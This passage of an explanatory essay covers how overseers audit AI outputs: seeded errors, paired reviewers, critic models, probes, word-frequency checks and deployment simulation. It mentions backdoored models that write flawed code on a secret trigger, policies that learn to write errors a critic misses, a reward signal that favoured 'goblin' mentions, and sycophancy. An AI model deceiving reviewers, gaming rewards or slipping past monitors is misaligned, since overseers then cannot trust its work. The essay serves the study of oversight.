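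**Seeded errors** are outputs with known faults that an auditor mixes into the queue without telling the reviewers. If reviewers accept 12 of 40 seeded errors, their estimated false-positive rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 18% to 45%. The auditor can also seed correct outputs to measure how often reviewers reject good work. METR did something similar when it gave maintainers 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted.

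The seeds have to resemble the current model's errors. Seeds taken from the programming model before training would have given a measured acceptance rate of about 30%, when reviewers were actually accepting 48% of the trained model's wrong programs. Fresh seeds can come from the current model, but someone first has to confirm that they are errors by a slower method, such as a full test suite or expert review with no time limit.

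Having two people review each output, and letting either reject it, catches more errors but also rejects more good work. If each reviewer accepts 48% of wrong programs and 75% of correct ones, and their errors are independent, the pair accepts 23% of the wrong programs and 56% of the correct ones. But a convincing program may mislead both reviewers. If the correlation between their acceptances of wrong programs is 0.4, the pair accepts 33% of them. A third reviewer who settles disagreements can't correct mistakes the first two share. The 82 SWE-bench problems that OpenAI later classified as faulty had each passed three reviewers.

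The effect of more time is harder to assess, because Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limits. Their results show that a few more seconds of the same work didn't protect evaluators, but they don't show that an extra hour would have been useless. The reference answers for the questions came from people without a time limit.

Another option is to train on feedback given after an outcome is known or simulated, as *RLHS* (2025) proposes. In its marketplace experiments, buyers later decide whether to keep or return an item, which can reveal that their first rating was too generous. Models trained this way did better than those trained by ordinary RLHF on every measure in tests outside the training domain. The method suits purchases better than advice whose effects take years to appear.

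Tools help most when they try cases the reviewer wouldn't think of. For the faulty `second_largest` function, a program can run the function on random lists of three digits and compare its results with those of a slow but simple correct version. About 13.5% of such lists expose the fault, so 20 random lists have about a 95% chance of catching it.

A probe, which is a detector that examines a model's internal activity, may fail on unfamiliar errors. Wen and colleagues tested one that had been nearly perfect at identifying flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them when a trigger appeared. The probe was little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model.

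### Help from a model critic

A model critic points out possible errors in an output, and a person makes the decision. The critic can examine more of a long program than a reviewer has time for. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on such aids had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here.

The reviewer may also come to depend on the critic. In an invented example, a reviewer working alone accepts 48 of 100 wrong programs. With a critic, the reviewer accepts only 10% of the wrong programs the critic flags but 70% of those it doesn't, because the absence of a flag is reassuring.

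| Wrong programs the critic flags | Flagged programs accepted | Unflagged programs accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 6 | 28 | 34 |
| 20 of 100 | 2 | 56 | 58 |

A good critic prevents 14 mistakes in this example, but one that misses most errors leaves the reviewer worse off than having no critic. During training, a good critic could start to miss most errors if the policy learns to write ones it overlooks. Critics can also have weaknesses of their own. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, agents identified lax tests as the main fault in less than half as many tasks as the engineers did.

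Auditors can limit this dependence by having reviewers record a verdict before they read the critic's comments, as OpenAI's engineers did in that audit. They can also have people check some outputs without the critic and compare the error rates. If the critic's comment is a concrete claim, such as that the program fails on [8, 8, 5], the reviewer can run the code instead of trusting the critic's explanation.

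### Faults that no single answer shows

Even a reviewer who judged every answer perfectly would miss a slight shift across thousands of them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports a harmless example, a 175% rise in the use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT after GPT-5.1 launched. A reviewer would have no reason to reject an answer for one playful metaphor.

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, this signal scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the personality. OpenAI then found many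 of the same words in GPT-5.5's training examples, though that model never offered the personality.

Reading answers by hand would have been a poor way to measure the increase. If the word had originally appeared in 1 of every 1,000 answers, a reviewer would have to read about 9,600 answers from each version to detect a 175% rise reliably. A program can count words in millions of answers, but someone has to choose the words. In this case, a safety researcher had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times, too few to establish a trend, and asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal habits.

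Other faults appear only in rare conditions. A model that writes flawed code after a secret trigger looks normal in any sample without the trigger. Some harmful patterns develop only over a long conversation, so a reviewer who reads one reply at a time may miss them. Rare problems can still affect many people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

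A sample also can't reveal faults in types of task it leaves out. In April 2025, OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company admitted that it hadn't focused on people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Adding more prompts about mathematics and coding would not have fixed these omissions.

OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes a way to draw the sample from real use. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. It then searches the new replies for new kinds of failure and estimates how common they will be after release. In tests with GPT-5 models, the method predicted trends in errors correctly 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. Replacing one reply can't show how a whole conversation would develop with the new model,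 because each user's earlier messages were responses to the old one. Recent conversations also can't include uses that people haven't yet discovered.

Outside audits are also harder because user conversations are private and, as OpenAI acknowledges, developers usually can't share them with independent researchers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the research paper on the method, investigates whether public chat collections could be used instead.
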